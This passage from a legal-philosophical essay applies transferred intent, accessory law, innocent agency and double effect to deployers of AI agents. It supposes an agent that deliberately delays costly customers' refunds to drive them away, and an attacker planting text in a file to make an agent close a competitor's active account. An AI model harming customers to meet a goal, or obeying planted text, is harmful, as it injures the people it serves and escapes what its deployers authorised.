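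The strongest cases for the type-oriented reading involve people who intend to kill but do not care whom. In *People v. Stone* (2009), decided by the Supreme Court of California, a man fired one shot from a truck toward a group of ten people and hit nobody. A lower court threw out his conviction for attempted murder because he had, at most, intended to kill someone in the group, not the particular teenager named in the charge. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that attempted murder requires an intent to kill "a human being, not a particular human being". It added that a terrorist who wants to kill as many people as possible, without knowing or caring who they are, can be just as guilty as someone who intends to kill a particular person.

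The court also had to distinguish intending to kill every member of a group from intending to kill one of them, whichever it turns out to be. It recommended that a standard jury instruction about intending to kill "anyone" in a danger zone say "everyone" instead. Someone who bombs an airliner to kill one passenger, while making sure that all of them die, can be guilty of attempting to murder each of them. But in People v. Perez (2010), the Supreme Court of California found that one bullet fired at a group, with no particular person as the target, supported only one count of attempted murder.

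Abolitionists think these cases settle Smith's case too. Husak quotes the legal scholar Joshua Dressler, who argues that Smith meant to kill a human being and did kill one, so no intent has to be transferred. Others argue that if all lives have equal value, the victim's identity should make no moral difference. Husak objects that an indiscriminate killer probably does kill his eventual victim intentionally, since he does not care who she is, whereas Smith killed White by accident. But he also describes a case that is hard for purists, in which Arthur fires one bullet at each of two enemies, and each bullet misses its target and kills the other enemy. On the purist view, Arthur has murdered neither, even though he wanted both dead and killed both. Husak concludes that purism remains coherent and that reasonable people may disagree about it.

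Eldar (2015), in *Examining Intent through the Lens of Complicity*, argues for the object-specific view using crimes with more than one participant. In one scenario, a gunman is about to shoot A when a second person deflects his hand so that he hits B. In another, the second person misleads the gunman into attacking B instead of A. In both, the second person seems to have murdered B by using the gunman. This is easy to explain if the gunman intended to kill A in particular, because he was then close to an innocent instrument in B's death. It is harder to explain if an intent to kill any person is enough, since the gunman already had that intent and the second person only changed who was killed.

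Eldar supports the point with a variation in which the second person deflects the shot so that it still kills A, but by blowing up a nearby gas tank. We feel much less inclined to treat that person as the murderer. A change of victim seems to matter in a way that a change of method does not. Eldar also concludes that the law should treat bad aim and mistaken identity alike.

The scenarios show that the second person's choice of B matters, but not quite that the gunman's intent must have been object-specific. A defender of the type-oriented view can hold both people guilty of B's murder, the gunman because he intended to kill a person and did so, and the second person because he deliberately arranged B's death. Eldar acknowledges in his notes that there may be no clear way to decide how abstractly the law should define the object of an intent.

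Two other critics of the doctrine focus on the victims. Tomlin (2022), in *Accidentally Killing on Purpose*, observes that if we say only that Smith murdered White, we leave out Black, whom Smith tried and failed to kill. Stark (2023), in *Recycled Malice*, imagines someone who burns down a neighbor's house to kill her and unknowingly also kills three overnight guests. If one intention can count toward every death, the arsonist has committed four murders, although he intended to kill only one person. Stark would drop the doctrine and ask separately what state of mind the offender had toward each victim. That is good advice for judging an agent that has acted on thousands of people, whichever theory of intent is right.

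### Why the dispute rarely decides a deployer's case

Both sides in this dispute start from someone who meant to harm a person. Even courts that transfer intent do so within limits. The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Regina v. Cunningham* describes two English precedents. In Latimer, a man who meant to injure one person injured another instead, and the court transferred the intent because he had intended that kind of harm. In Pembliton, the court did not let an intent to injure a person count as an intent to damage property. Ordinary moral judgment seems to limit transfer too. Westen (2013), in *The Significance of Transferred Intent*, argues that people's views about guilt in such cases depend on whether the victim was reasonably foreseeable and whether the harm came from the same kind of threat.

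The company did not intend to harm anyone, so there is no malice to transfer to the owner. The type-oriented view does not help her case either. Under that view, the company intended to close an inactive account without knowing whose it was, but this is already true under an "every" approval. It does not follow that the company intended to destroy records that someone needs, because closing an inactive account is a kind of act that usually hurts nobody.

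The result changes when the deployer approves something harmful. Suppose a debt collector tells an AI agent to send debtors letters that falsely threaten them with arrest. A man whom nobody at the firm has heard of receives one and is terrified. On the type-oriented view, the firm intended to deceive and frighten him as a debtor. The object-specific view hardly helps the firm because, as Eldar notes, purists do not require a particular target when someone set out to cause harm generally. Telling the agent to threaten whichever ten debtors looked most likely to pay would not help the firm much either. The firm would not have intended to threaten every debtor, but it would have intended ten people to receive false threats, and he was one of them.

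The two views give different answers when a deployer has a particular victim in mind and the agent harms someone else. Suppose a restaurant owner tells an agent to get a critic's account suspended by filing false complaints, and the agent gets another user with the same name suspended instead. On the type-oriented view, the owner intended to have a user suspended on false grounds, and that is what happened. On the object-specific view, he tried to wrong the critic, and his fault toward the other user depends on whether he was reckless or negligent about the mix-up. He behaved badly on both views, but only the object-specific description includes both people he wronged.

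Sometimes an outsider has a particular target in mind. An attacker might plant text in a customer's file that misleads the company's agent into treating a competitor's active account as dormant, much as Eldar's second person misleads the gunman. The attacker intended that particular loss, while the company intended to close dormant accounts and the attacker deliberately chose an active one.

### Applying the test

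Judging a real case starts with asking the people who approved the class why they approved it. The questioning continues until their answers reach an aim that needs no further explanation, such as saving money. The descriptions that come up along the way are the ones the deployer adopted as reasons. Policy memos, instructions to the agent and discussions of alternatives written at the time are better evidence than what people say after a complaint.

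The next question is whether the harm follows from one of those descriptions or from a fact about the particular instance the AI chose. A false threat of arrest is harmful as described, whoever receives it. Closing an account harms its owner only if some further fact is true, in this case that she still needed what was in it. That fact was specific to her account and was not part of the company's reasons.

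Some harms accompany every instance without being anyone's reason for acting. For example, each account closure might forfeit a $5 credit. One test is to ask whether the company would have failed at what it set out to do if the accounts had closed but customers had kept their credits. If it wanted only the storage space, it would not have failed, so it foresaw the forfeits without intending them. If it chose inactive accounts in order to pocket the credits, it would have failed, so it intended every forfeit, even though its instruction to the agent might be the same in both cases.

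Whether the deployer intended an outcome depends on the description that led him to approve the class of actions, which may differ from the description in his instruction. A landlord might tell an AI agent to reject applicants from certain postal districts. If he chose those districts because of the ethnic group that lives there, he intends to reject people of that group, even though the instruction never mentions them and he has never seen their applications. If he chose the districts because he wrongly believed that their residents tend to default on rent, the same people lose the same apartments. He may have seriously wronged them, but he did not reject them because of their ethnicity.

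By this test, the company did not intend to destroy records that the owner needed, and that would be true even if it had learned from two earlier complaints to expect such losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* records that she distinguished choosing to kill innocent people as a means from choosing something else that one knows, as a statistical certainty, will kill them. She thought the second might or might not be murder, depending on the details. A company that expected the losses because of the complaints would have to justify going ahead, but the losses would still not be its reason for closing accounts.

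## Comparing the law on people who order a crime and leave the details to another

Criminal courts have long judged people who ordered or assisted a crime but left someone else to decide when, how or against whom to commit it. Such people resemble a deployer who approves a class of actions. But most deployers approve lawful classes, such as refunds or account closures, so the cases can guide judgments about them only by analogy. The cases are most useful for judging how much a person can leave to someone else and still be responsible for the other's choices.

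The person who commits the crime is the perpetrator. An accessory helps or encourages the perpetrator, and an instigator is an accessory who induces the perpetrator to commit the crime. English law convicts accessories of the perpetrator's own offense. German law punishes instigators at the same level as perpetrators but requires a lower sentence for people who only helped (Krebs, 2015, *Joint Criminal Enterprise in English and German Law*).

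### Helping with an unspecified crime

In *R v Bainbridge* (1959), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had bought oxygen cutting equipment that burglars used some weeks later to break into a bank. He admitted suspecting that the people he bought it for wanted it for something illegal, but said he knew nothing about a bank. A supplier must know, not merely suspect, that a crime of the relevant type is planned, but need not know the date or the premises, because otherwise suppliers could avoid liability by not asking for those details.

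In *Participating in Crime* (2007), the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, called the word "type" too amorphous to be a secure basis for liability. It imagined someone who hands over a stolen credit card, expecting the recipient to buy goods with it by deception. The recipient instead uses the card to slip a door latch and burgle a house. Both offenses came under the Theft Act 1968, so on one view they are of the same type, although the acts have little in common. Approvals for AI agents can be just as vague. If a company approves "account maintenance", almost anything the agent does to an account is of the approved type.

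In *R v Maxwell* (1978), the House of Lords based its decision on what the helper had contemplated. Maxwell belonged to the Ulster Volunteer Force, a terrorist organization in Northern Ireland. In January 1976 he drove to the Crosskeys Inn to show the way to strangers in a car behind him, then went home. One of the strangers left a pipe bomb with a burning fuse in the hallway while 30 to 40 people were in the bar. The landlord's son pulled out the fuse and detonator. Maxwell told the police that he knew "something was on" but that nobody had told him what. His lawyer argued that he could not have aided a crime he did not know about.

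The House of Lords upheld Maxwell's conviction. According to the Court of Appeal's review of the case in *S & H v R* (2011), the trial judge found that he knew the men were going to attack the inn and had the means with them, "be they bomb, bullet or incendiary device". Lord Scarman reasoned that Maxwell must have thought a bomb attack very likely. The Court of Appeal quotes a textbook on the resulting rule, under which a helper who foresees that the perpetrator will commit crime X, Y or Z, without knowing which, is guilty of whichever one the perpetrator commits. The rule does not cover a crime the helper never contemplated.

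Suppose a debt collection firm tells an AI agent to frighten debtors by whatever means works best, expecting it to use false threats of arrest, calls to employers or forged court papers. By analogy with Maxwell, the firm would be responsible for whichever of these the agent chose, even if the firm had never decided on that method itself.

Parliament later put a similar idea into section 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007. Under that section, a person commits an offense by doing something that could help with one or more of several crimes, believing that at least one of them will happen but not knowing which. In *S & H*, prosecutors used the section against people accused of supplying drug dealers with chemicals for diluting class A or class B drugs. The Court of Appeal said that such a supplier need not know who will commit the crime or who the victim will be, but must believe that one of the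 crimes will happen, not just that one might.

### Foresight and intention after Jogee

From 1985, English courts convicted some accessories on less than this. If two people set out to commit one crime and one of them committed another, the other person was guilty of that crime too if he had foreseen that it might happen. The UK Supreme Court ended that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Jogee had shouted encouragement from outside a house while his companion Hirsi confronted a man in the hallway and fatally stabbed him with a knife from the kitchen. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he encouraged Hirsi and realized that Hirsi might stab the man with intent to do him really serious harm.

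The Supreme Court held that courts had wrongly treated foresight as intention, when it is only evidence of intention. An accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime and must know any existing facts that make it criminal. If the crime requires a particular intent, the accessory must intend to help the perpetrator act with that intent. In the court's example, a man encourages a friend to take someone's bicycle without permission and return it after use. If the friend keeps it, the friend is guilty of theft, but the man who encouraged him is guilty only of the lesser offense of unauthorized taking.

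Jogee left Maxwell intact, so an accessory can still intend to help with any of a range of crimes. The accessory need not want any of them to happen. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of someone who supplies a weapon to help another person commit a crime but doesn't care whether that person uses it. An intention can also be conditional. Bank robbers may hope not to fire their guns but still intend to use them if they meet resistance. A deployer who orders a lawful task, knowing that the agent might do something wrongful along the way, does not necessarily have even a conditional intention. That depends on whether the deployer's plan included the wrongful act if the occasion arose.

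### How definite an order must be

Under German law, an order to commit a crime can be too vague to make the person who gave it an instigator. The leading case is BGHSt 34, 63, decided in 1986 by the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A man told an acquaintance who needed money that he would have to "do" a bank or a petrol station, and the acquaintance went on to rob a bank. The court held that the remark was too general to make the speaker an instigator. The BGH (2017) restated the reasoning that an instigator must have the crime's essential features in mind, because he answers for it just as the perpetrator does. He need not know every detail, but he must picture a particular event at least in outline. The man in the 1986 case had pictured only a kind of crime and two kinds of target.

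The 2017 defendant met the test. He knew that an associate could order railway tickets illegally, and told him the departure and destination stations shortly before each order. He did not know how the associate placed the orders, but the BGH upheld the defendant's conviction for instigating computer fraud.

BGH case 6 StR 179/23 (2023) concerned a man who hated his neighbor and was ready to pay up to €10,000 to have him injured so badly that he could never live independently again. He accepted that the neighbor might die. He lacked the right contacts, so he recruited a second man, who introduced him to three possible attackers. They gave up, at least for the time being, after hearing that the police knew of the plan. A regional court acquitted both men, partly because their agreement to find someone was too vague. The BGH considered the charge of agreeing to instigate a serious crime, which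 German law punishes even if nobody carries out the crime.

The BGH set the acquittals aside and sent the case back for a new trial. The two men had settled the victim, the motive and the period, which was before Christmas 2021 and while they were both away. They left the attacker to choose a suitable occasion and method. It was enough that they accepted whatever he chose, because an agreement may leave time, place and manner open as long as these are not completely vague.

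Papathanasiou and Bauch (2026), in *Die (Ketten-)Anstiftung und ihre Vorrangstellung gegenüber der Beihilfe*, add that an instigator need not know the perpetrators. They discuss a courier who told a middleman that a garage owner kept large sums of cash, accepting that the middleman might pass this on to robbers the courier had never met. In 2024 the BGH held that the trial court should have considered whether the courier was an instigator. Papathanasiou and Bauch quote the criminal law scholar Claus Roxin's remark that the perpetrator "makes" the crime while the instigator makes the perpetrator, and observe that the perpetrator regularly chooses when, where and how to commit the crime.

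The 1986 case could come out differently under English and German law. Under Bainbridge, someone who intentionally encourages a bank robbery need not know which bank. The German rule is stricter for instigators, and Papathanasiou and Bauch note that it requires less of people who only help.

The German rule protects people who talk carelessly. The man who suggested a bank or a petrol station gave his acquaintance an idea, but the acquaintance still had to decide whether to act on it. A deployer does much more than suggest an idea. The company in the account-closing example gave its agent a description, a customer database and the power to delete records, then set it to work. Its order to close every account with no login for 12 months also identified the targets more exactly than "a bank or a petrol station" does. An order to close whichever accounts look abandoned is less definite, but the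 company's records still limit the choice. Deployers can therefore seldom argue that their instructions were too vague to count as orders.

### Hitting the wrong target

In the case of Rose and Rosahl, decided in 1859, a timber merchant named Rosahl promised Rose a reward for killing a carpenter named Schliebe. Rose lay in wait at dusk and shot a 17-year-old named Harnisch, whom he mistook for Schliebe. Rose was clearly guilty of murder despite the mistake, since he had meant to kill the person in front of him. The Prussian supreme court held that the mistake did not excuse Rosahl either, and that he was guilty of instigating the murder.

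The BGH reached the same result in 1990 in the farm heir case, BGHSt 37, 214. A farmer hired a man to kill his son. He described the son's appearance and habits and showed the man a photograph. The killer waited in a stable that the son usually passed through, and in the dark he shot a neighbor of similar build who came in carrying a bag, as the son often did. The court convicted the farmer of instigating murder, but on narrower grounds than in Rosahl's case. It held that an instigator remains liable despite the perpetrator's mistake of identity if the departure from the plan was foreseeable in ordinary experience, so that no different assessment of the crime is justified.

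In case 4 StR 488/23, the BGH (2024) applied this test to arson. A man who suspected someone of reporting him to the police asked a former fellow prisoner to burn the garage on that person's family farmstead. He showed the recruit the property briefly at night from a moving car and later sent him a screenshot with the wrong address. Google Maps led the arsonists to a street 500 meters away, where they set fire to another family's garage. When the man saw that the farmstead was undamaged, he told them to try again, and they returned to the same wrong house. The owner put out both fires. The man then discovered the mistake, drove the recruit to the farmstead and told him to burn exactly "this house". The third fire caused €1.6 million of damage.

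The court upheld convictions for instigating all three fires. The man had deliberately given up control of events, and he had created the risk of confusion through the brief look in the dark and the wrong address. The court mentioned Google Maps when setting out the facts but did not rely on it in its reasoning. A company that gives its AI agent a list containing the wrong customer number has a similarly weak case for blaming the agent when it closes that customer's account.

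On the rival view, the instigator is guilty only of an attempt concerning the intended victim, and perhaps of negligence toward the actual one. The BGH names Karl Binding, Bernd Schünemann and Luís Greco among the dissenters. Supporters of this view can argue that, from Rosahl's position, Harnisch's death resembles a stray shot. Rosahl aimed Rose at Schliebe as a gunman aims a gun, and German law does not transfer the intent behind a stray shot to the person it hits. Binding also asked what would follow if the hired killer noticed his mistake and kept killing until he got the right man. On the majority's view, the instigator might have to answer for several murders although he ordered one.

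The usual reply is that the order covered only one killing. But if Harnisch's death counts as that killing, Rosahl would not be answerable for a later killing of Schliebe, the only death he wanted. The 2024 case does not resolve this, because the arsonists thought they had finished after each fire and went out again only when the man told them to. Still, the majority has the better argument when an instigator leaves the perpetrator to identify the victim. Someone who hands over that task takes on its ordinary risk of error and should not gain from staying away from the scene.

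The foreseeability test is consistent with Jogee, which holds that even actual foresight does not amount to intention. Rosahl and the farmer already intended a murder, and foreseeability decides only whether the change of victim matters. Jogee concerned whether the accessory had intended the crime at all. Foreseeability therefore cannot turn a company's intention to close inactive accounts into an intention to harm their owners.

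The German cases also depend on the two targets being equivalent in law. Schliebe and Harnisch were both human beings, which is all the law of murder requires of a victim. An AI agent that closes an active account by mistaking it for an inactive one has acted outside the approved class, whereas Rose confused two members of the same class. The closure therefore does not count as something the company ordered under the German rule.

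### Departing from the order on purpose

Courts distinguish between a perpetrator who deliberately does something other than what was asked and one who makes a mistake. Sir Michael Foster, an eighteenth-century English judge whom the UK Supreme Court quotes, wrote that a perpetrator who knowingly commits a different kind of felony from the one requested "will stand single in that offence". If he changes only the time, place or manner, the person who asked for the crime remains guilty. German law makes a similar distinction. In Krebs's example, a person persuades another to steal a purse. If the thief uses violence, he commits robbery, but the instigator is guilty only of instigating theft.

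The old case of Saunders and Archer fits this pattern. Archer had supplied the poison but was not convicted. A common explanation is that Saunders saw his daughter eating the apple and did not stop her, so her death resulted from his own choice rather than from a mistake in carrying out the plan.

A change of target is harder to judge than a change of crime. The Law Commission describes a line of authority under which someone who pays for the murder of a particular person is liable if the killer murders someone else by mistake, but not if the killer does so deliberately. It then raises cases that this rule leaves unclear. For example, if a man encourages a thief to take a Rolls-Royce and the thief takes the same owner's Bentley, the man probably would not mind, so it is hard to say whether the thief has departed from the request.

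It is uncertain whether software can depart from an order "deliberately", but we can still distinguish an agent that misapplies the company's description from one that replaces it. An agent that misreads a login date has misapplied "inactive". If it closes large active accounts because that cuts the storage bill faster, it has adopted a different description. The company ordered neither closure, but misreading a date is an ordinary risk of the task it set, whereas closing the large accounts is closer to the hired thief's robbery. The company might still be at fault for failing to prevent the closure of the large accounts.

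An act can also match an order without resulting from it. The Law Commission retells an example in which a man encourages another to murder someone. The other man later kills a stranger in a football riot, and the stranger turns out to be the intended victim. The first man is not an accessory to the murder, because the killing was not done on his advice. Similarly, if an attacker's planted text makes an AI agent close an account that happens to be inactive, the closure matches the company's description but may have had nothing to do with its order.

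### Treating the AI as a tool or as a free chooser

All these rules presuppose a guilty human perpetrator. Krebs explains that under German law nobody can be an instigator or helper unless someone else has committed the offense intentionally and unlawfully. English law also generally requires an offense by another person before an accessory can be convicted. No current court treats an AI as a criminal, whether or not one could ever deserve blame. A deployer who uses an AI agent to commit a crime is therefore not an accessory in the ordinary sense.

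Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone who is not guilty of it counts as the perpetrator. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a man asks a courier to deliver a package without telling him that it contains a bomb. The recipient dies, as the man had hoped, and the man is guilty of murder although the courier is innocent. The intermediary can also be a child under the age of criminal responsibility. German writers call the intermediary a "human tool", and Krebs notes that the person behind the tool must have the state of mind that the crime requires.

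A free choice by another person can break the causal chain between an act and its result. In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), a man prepared a syringe of heroin for an acquaintance, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the acquaintance had made a free and informed decision to inject the drug. The law treats adults of sound mind as making their own decisions, so the supplier had not caused the injection. If an AI agent's selection counted as a free choice of this kind, the company that deployed it could argue that the agent, not the company, had caused the harm.

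Innocent agency fits an AI agent better. The rule about free choice requires a responsible person who can take over the blame for the decision, and an AI agent is not one. The deployer also put the agent to work so that it would make these selections. Strictly, the doctrine is about people, and German law is worded as committing an offense "through another person", so software may be closer to a trap or a timed bomb. This makes little practical difference, because in either case what the deployer is guilty of depends on his own state of mind.

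A person who intends harm to whoever is selected is no less guilty for leaving the selection to an innocent intermediary. Suppose a bomber tells an unsuspecting courier to deliver the package to whichever house on the street has a light on. The courier selects the victim, but the bomber is still guilty of murder. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent, even though it makes the choice itself and an innocent agent normally carries out a choice that someone else has already made.

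A person who authorizes a crime can be convicted as a perpetrator even when the person who carries it out is also guilty. Border guards in East Germany shot people who were trying to reach the West. The officials who authorized the shootings did not choose the victims, and the guards were guilty of the killings. As Krebs recounts, German courts at first convicted the officials only as accessories, but the BGH held on appeal that they were perpetrators too. It relied on the doctrine of the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator", which covers people who exploit an organization that runs almost automatically once set in motion. Of all these cases, this one comes closest to class approval, since officials approved a kind of killing and others carried out the instances.

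A deployer may still have a defense when an agent does something bizarre. The UK Supreme Court accepted in Jogee that an accessory is not criminally responsible for a death caused by an "overwhelming supervening act" that nobody in his position could have contemplated. This defense suits AI agents because it depends on how unforeseeable the act was and does not require the actor to have acted freely. California's law on autonomous AI leaves room for a similar argument.

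### When the approved class is lawful

The company that closed the dormant accounts did not order a crime, so its position is more like that of the solicitors in *Johnson v Youden* (1950), which the UK Supreme Court describes in *Jogee*. A builder sold a house for £250 more than the law allowed and took the extra money in advance. He then hired a firm of solicitors to handle the sale, and two of the partners knew nothing about the payment. Magistrates convicted these two of aiding the offense, but a higher court quashed the convictions because the partners had not known the fact that made the sale criminal. The company likewise did not know that the owner still needed her records.

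The comparison helps the company less if it had kept count of earlier complaints. The two solicitors did not know of any illegal payment, whereas a company with such a count would expect some harmful closures without knowing which accounts they would involve. Under section 46, not knowing which crime will follow need not excuse someone who believes that one of several will. By analogy, the company could not defend itself merely by saying that it did not know whose records it would destroy.

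## Judging harm that was foreseen but not intended

If a company expects its closures to destroy some needed records but doesn't want them to, it can still argue that the losses were a regrettable side effect of something worthwhile. Philosophers judge such arguments with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even if causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong.

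The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the distinction between intended and foreseen harm to Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether a person may kill an attacker in self-defense. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, only one of them intended. A defender who means to save his own life, and uses no more force than he needs, may act lawfully even if the attacker dies. Modern writers usually illustrate the doctrine with two bomber pilots, one who kills civilians to break the enemy's will and another who bombs a military target knowing that the blast will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think only the second pilot could be acting permissibly, although the deaths are equally certain.

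Catholic writers later set out four conditions, all of which the act must meet:

1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Michael Walzer, writing about war in 1977, argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must also try to reduce it, even if they have to run extra risks or give up some of the benefit.

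The conditions prohibit much unintended harm. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew was poisonous with imagined gravediggers who sold the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers need people to die, but Foot says that morality and law would treat both groups as murderers. Earning a living does not justify killing customers, whether or not the seller intends their deaths.

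### Applying the conditions to the closures

The company made one decision about 20,000 closures, so the conditions have to apply to the class. Closing accounts with no login for 12 months is permissible in itself if the customers' contracts allow it. Some classes mix permissible and wrongful acts, such as "messages that get people to pay", which covers both polite reminders and false threats. A deployer should separate the two before asking about side effects.

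The company also seems to meet the second and third conditions, because it would have saved just as much storage if every deleted file had been worthless.

The philosopher Warren Quinn drew the line differently, in a way that is less favorable to the company. He called harm "direct" when it comes to people partly because someone deliberately involved them in something and their involvement served that person's purpose. The harm itself need not be useful. The company deleted the owner's data to free space, and the deletion hurt her. The company was keeping the data on her behalf, which weakens any claim that it made use of her data and not of her. Quinn thought direct harm could be justified, but only by a larger benefit than indirect harm would need. By his standard, the company needs a better reason for the deletions than for a server move that slowed its website for a day.

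To judge whether the harm is proportionate, the company should compare a year's savings with a year's losses. If it compared the few cents saved on this owner's account with the loss of her records, no such policy could pass. Governments also reason about whole policies. Foot remarks that it is all right to raise a country's level of education even if statistics predict that more suicides will follow. But education benefits the public, whereas the company is cutting its own bill. The company also agreed to look after its customers' files, and Peter Cataldo's summary of the Catholic tradition, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the strength of one's obligation to prevent the harm among the things to weigh. Critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre object that "proportionate" is too vague to settle anything, and that more specific duties actually determine what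 is permissible. Their objection has some force here, because most of the argument would be about what a business owes people whose data it holds.

Walzer's condition is easier to apply. The company could have emailed every owner a month beforehand, or kept the deleted files for another 90 days. Humanitarian law similarly requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians, and to warn them of attacks that may affect them unless circumstances do not permit it. Warning 20,000 people by software takes little effort. If the company skipped the warning, it does not satisfy the doctrine even if its savings far outweighed the losses, because it could have reduced the losses while keeping nearly all the savings.

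### When the AI uses harm as a means

Now suppose the company tells an agent to "reduce the number of costly customers", meaning those who cost more to serve than they pay. The agent controls the support queue and refund processing. It discovers that customers leave sooner when they have to wait, so it moves the costly ones to the back of the queue and delays their refunds. Within three months, 400 of them have left.

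In this version, the bad service is a means rather than a side effect, because the agent would have gained nothing if the customers had put up with the delays and stayed. A manager who had thought of this method and ordered it would fail the third condition, however much money it saved. But the manager who approved the instruction may have imagined that the agent would write better help pages to reduce calls, or move people to cheaper plans. If so, it is unclear whether the bad service was the manager's means or only the agent's.

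It was the agent's, if software can have means at all. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test that applies to software. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and knowingly destroys Alice's car as well. If Bob were sure to get the insurance money anyway, he would no longer want the fire. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would want it just as much. So he intended to get the money and did not intend to destroy the car. In simplified form, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes Y if there is some alternative policy π′ for which

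E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. U is how well things go by the agent's own goal, and E is the expected value. In words, once the agent is guaranteed Y, it has no reason left to prefer what it did. If the costly customers were going to leave anyway, the agent could serve them normally and do just as well, so it intended their departure. It intended their frustration too, because frustrated customers would have left even if their refunds had arrived on time.

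Ward and colleagues also describe a way to run the test without knowing what the software believes, by changing the situation and seeing whether its behavior changes. When a user told GPT-4, an OpenAI model, about a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, it told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the test, it had intended to get the user help. The company could mark some costly customers as already leaving and see whether their refunds speed up. The result would be only evidence, because the test can mislead when applied naively. GPT-4 translated instructions for making explosives but refused when the user claimed to know them already, which by the same test implies that it intended to teach the user to make explosives.

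Even good evidence about the agent's means would not show what the manager intended. Bad service was part of her plan if she had thought of it as one possible method and accepted whatever worked. Similarly, a bomb attack was among the crimes Maxwell expected when he led the way to the inn. If bad service never occurred to her, it was not part of her plan, and she was at most negligent at that point. Once she reads a report explaining why the 400 customers left and lets the agent continue, she is using the method herself.

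The doctrine does not excuse managers who give the least thought to methods, though it may seem to because they have the fewest bad intentions. They cannot try to reduce a harm without asking how it might come about. The manager gave an agent control over customers' refunds and an incentive to drive those customers away. Ward and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a video recommender rewarded for keeping people watching does equally well by showing them what they like or something addictive. If the manager never asked whether her agent could also meet its goal by harmful means, she fails Walzer's condition, even though she did not intend anyone to suffer.

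### The closeness problem

The doctrine only works if one can tell a harm that is part of a plan from a harm that is merely close to it. Foot imagines a fat man stuck in the mouth of a cave while floodwater rises around the explorers trapped behind him, who have dynamite. She thinks nobody should accept the excuse that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and that his death was a side effect, but she admits that supporters of the doctrine have difficulty saying where the line falls. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and it also arises in the doctrine's traditional application to pregnancy. Supporters hold that a surgeon who removes a pregnant woman's cancerous uterus only foresees the death of the fetus, while one who performs an abortion to save the woman intends it. Drawing on work by Joseph Boyle and Davis, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one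 could as easily call the death a side effect in both cases or an intended means in both, and reports that no clear solution has emerged.

Judges have also had to decide whether people intend harm that they foresee but do not aim at. Duff's *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* discusses Lord Hailsham's example of a man who blows up an airliner in flight to collect insurance on its cargo. The man does not need the passengers to die, but Lord Hailsham held that people also intend the "inseparable consequences" of what they aim at.

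Whether a consequence is inseparable from an act can depend on how one describes the act. Deleting the only copy of this owner's records was bound to deprive her of them, but the company approved the closure of inactive accounts, and nearly all such closures deprive nobody of anything they need. As Anscombe argued, what an agent intends depends on the description under which it acts, so inseparability should be judged for the class of actions the company approved. By that standard, the company's plan is inseparable from deleting data but not from destroying records that someone needs.

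The instruction "Reduce the number of costly customers" leaves much more room for argument, because it describes no method and its wording can support both sides. The manager can say that she wanted fewer costly customers and never wanted anyone to suffer, though this defense is uncomfortably similar to that of the explorers with their dynamite. A customer can reply that driving people away was exactly what she asked for.

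How closely a harm was tied to the plan depends partly on which methods were realistically open to the agent. If the agent controlled only the support queue and refunds, most of the ways it could make customers leave involved treating them badly, so that harm was closely tied to the plan, whatever the manager had pictured. If it could also rewrite the help pages and offer cheaper plans, the harm was less closely tied to the plan. A deployer who gives an agent a vague goal should therefore expect people to judge the plan partly by the powers the agent was given.

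Judgments of closeness are also open to bias. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) summarizes the Knobe effect, named after the philosopher Joshua Knobe. A chief executive starts a program for profit and says he does not care how it affects the environment. People tend to say he harmed the environment intentionally if the program harms it, but not that he helped it intentionally if the program helps it. So people may call a harm intended because they already disapprove of it, in which case the doctrine would repeat their disapproval instead of explaining it.

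Language models can show the same bias. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared versions of Gemma, Llama and Mistral before and after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model for use. The bias was weak before fine-tuning and significantly stronger afterwards in all the models tested. A company that asks a chatbot to sort its incidents into intended harms and side effects may therefore get biased answers. Whoever sorts them should write down what the plan needed to succeed before looking at how badly it turned out.

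### Harm foreseen as certain in criminal law

English murder law treats some foreseen harm as if it were intended. The leading case is the House of Lords decision in *R v Woollin* (1998). Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the boy's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. Murder requires an intent to kill or cause really serious injury. The trial judge told the jury they could find this intent if Woollin had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury.

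The House of Lords quashed Woollin's murder conviction and substituted manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that the phrase "substantial risk" blurred the line between intention and recklessness. The jury could find intent if Woollin had foreseen serious injury as virtually certain, but foreseeing a lesser risk was not enough. Lord Steyn accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team might therefore escape a murder conviction. He also noted that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout criminal law.

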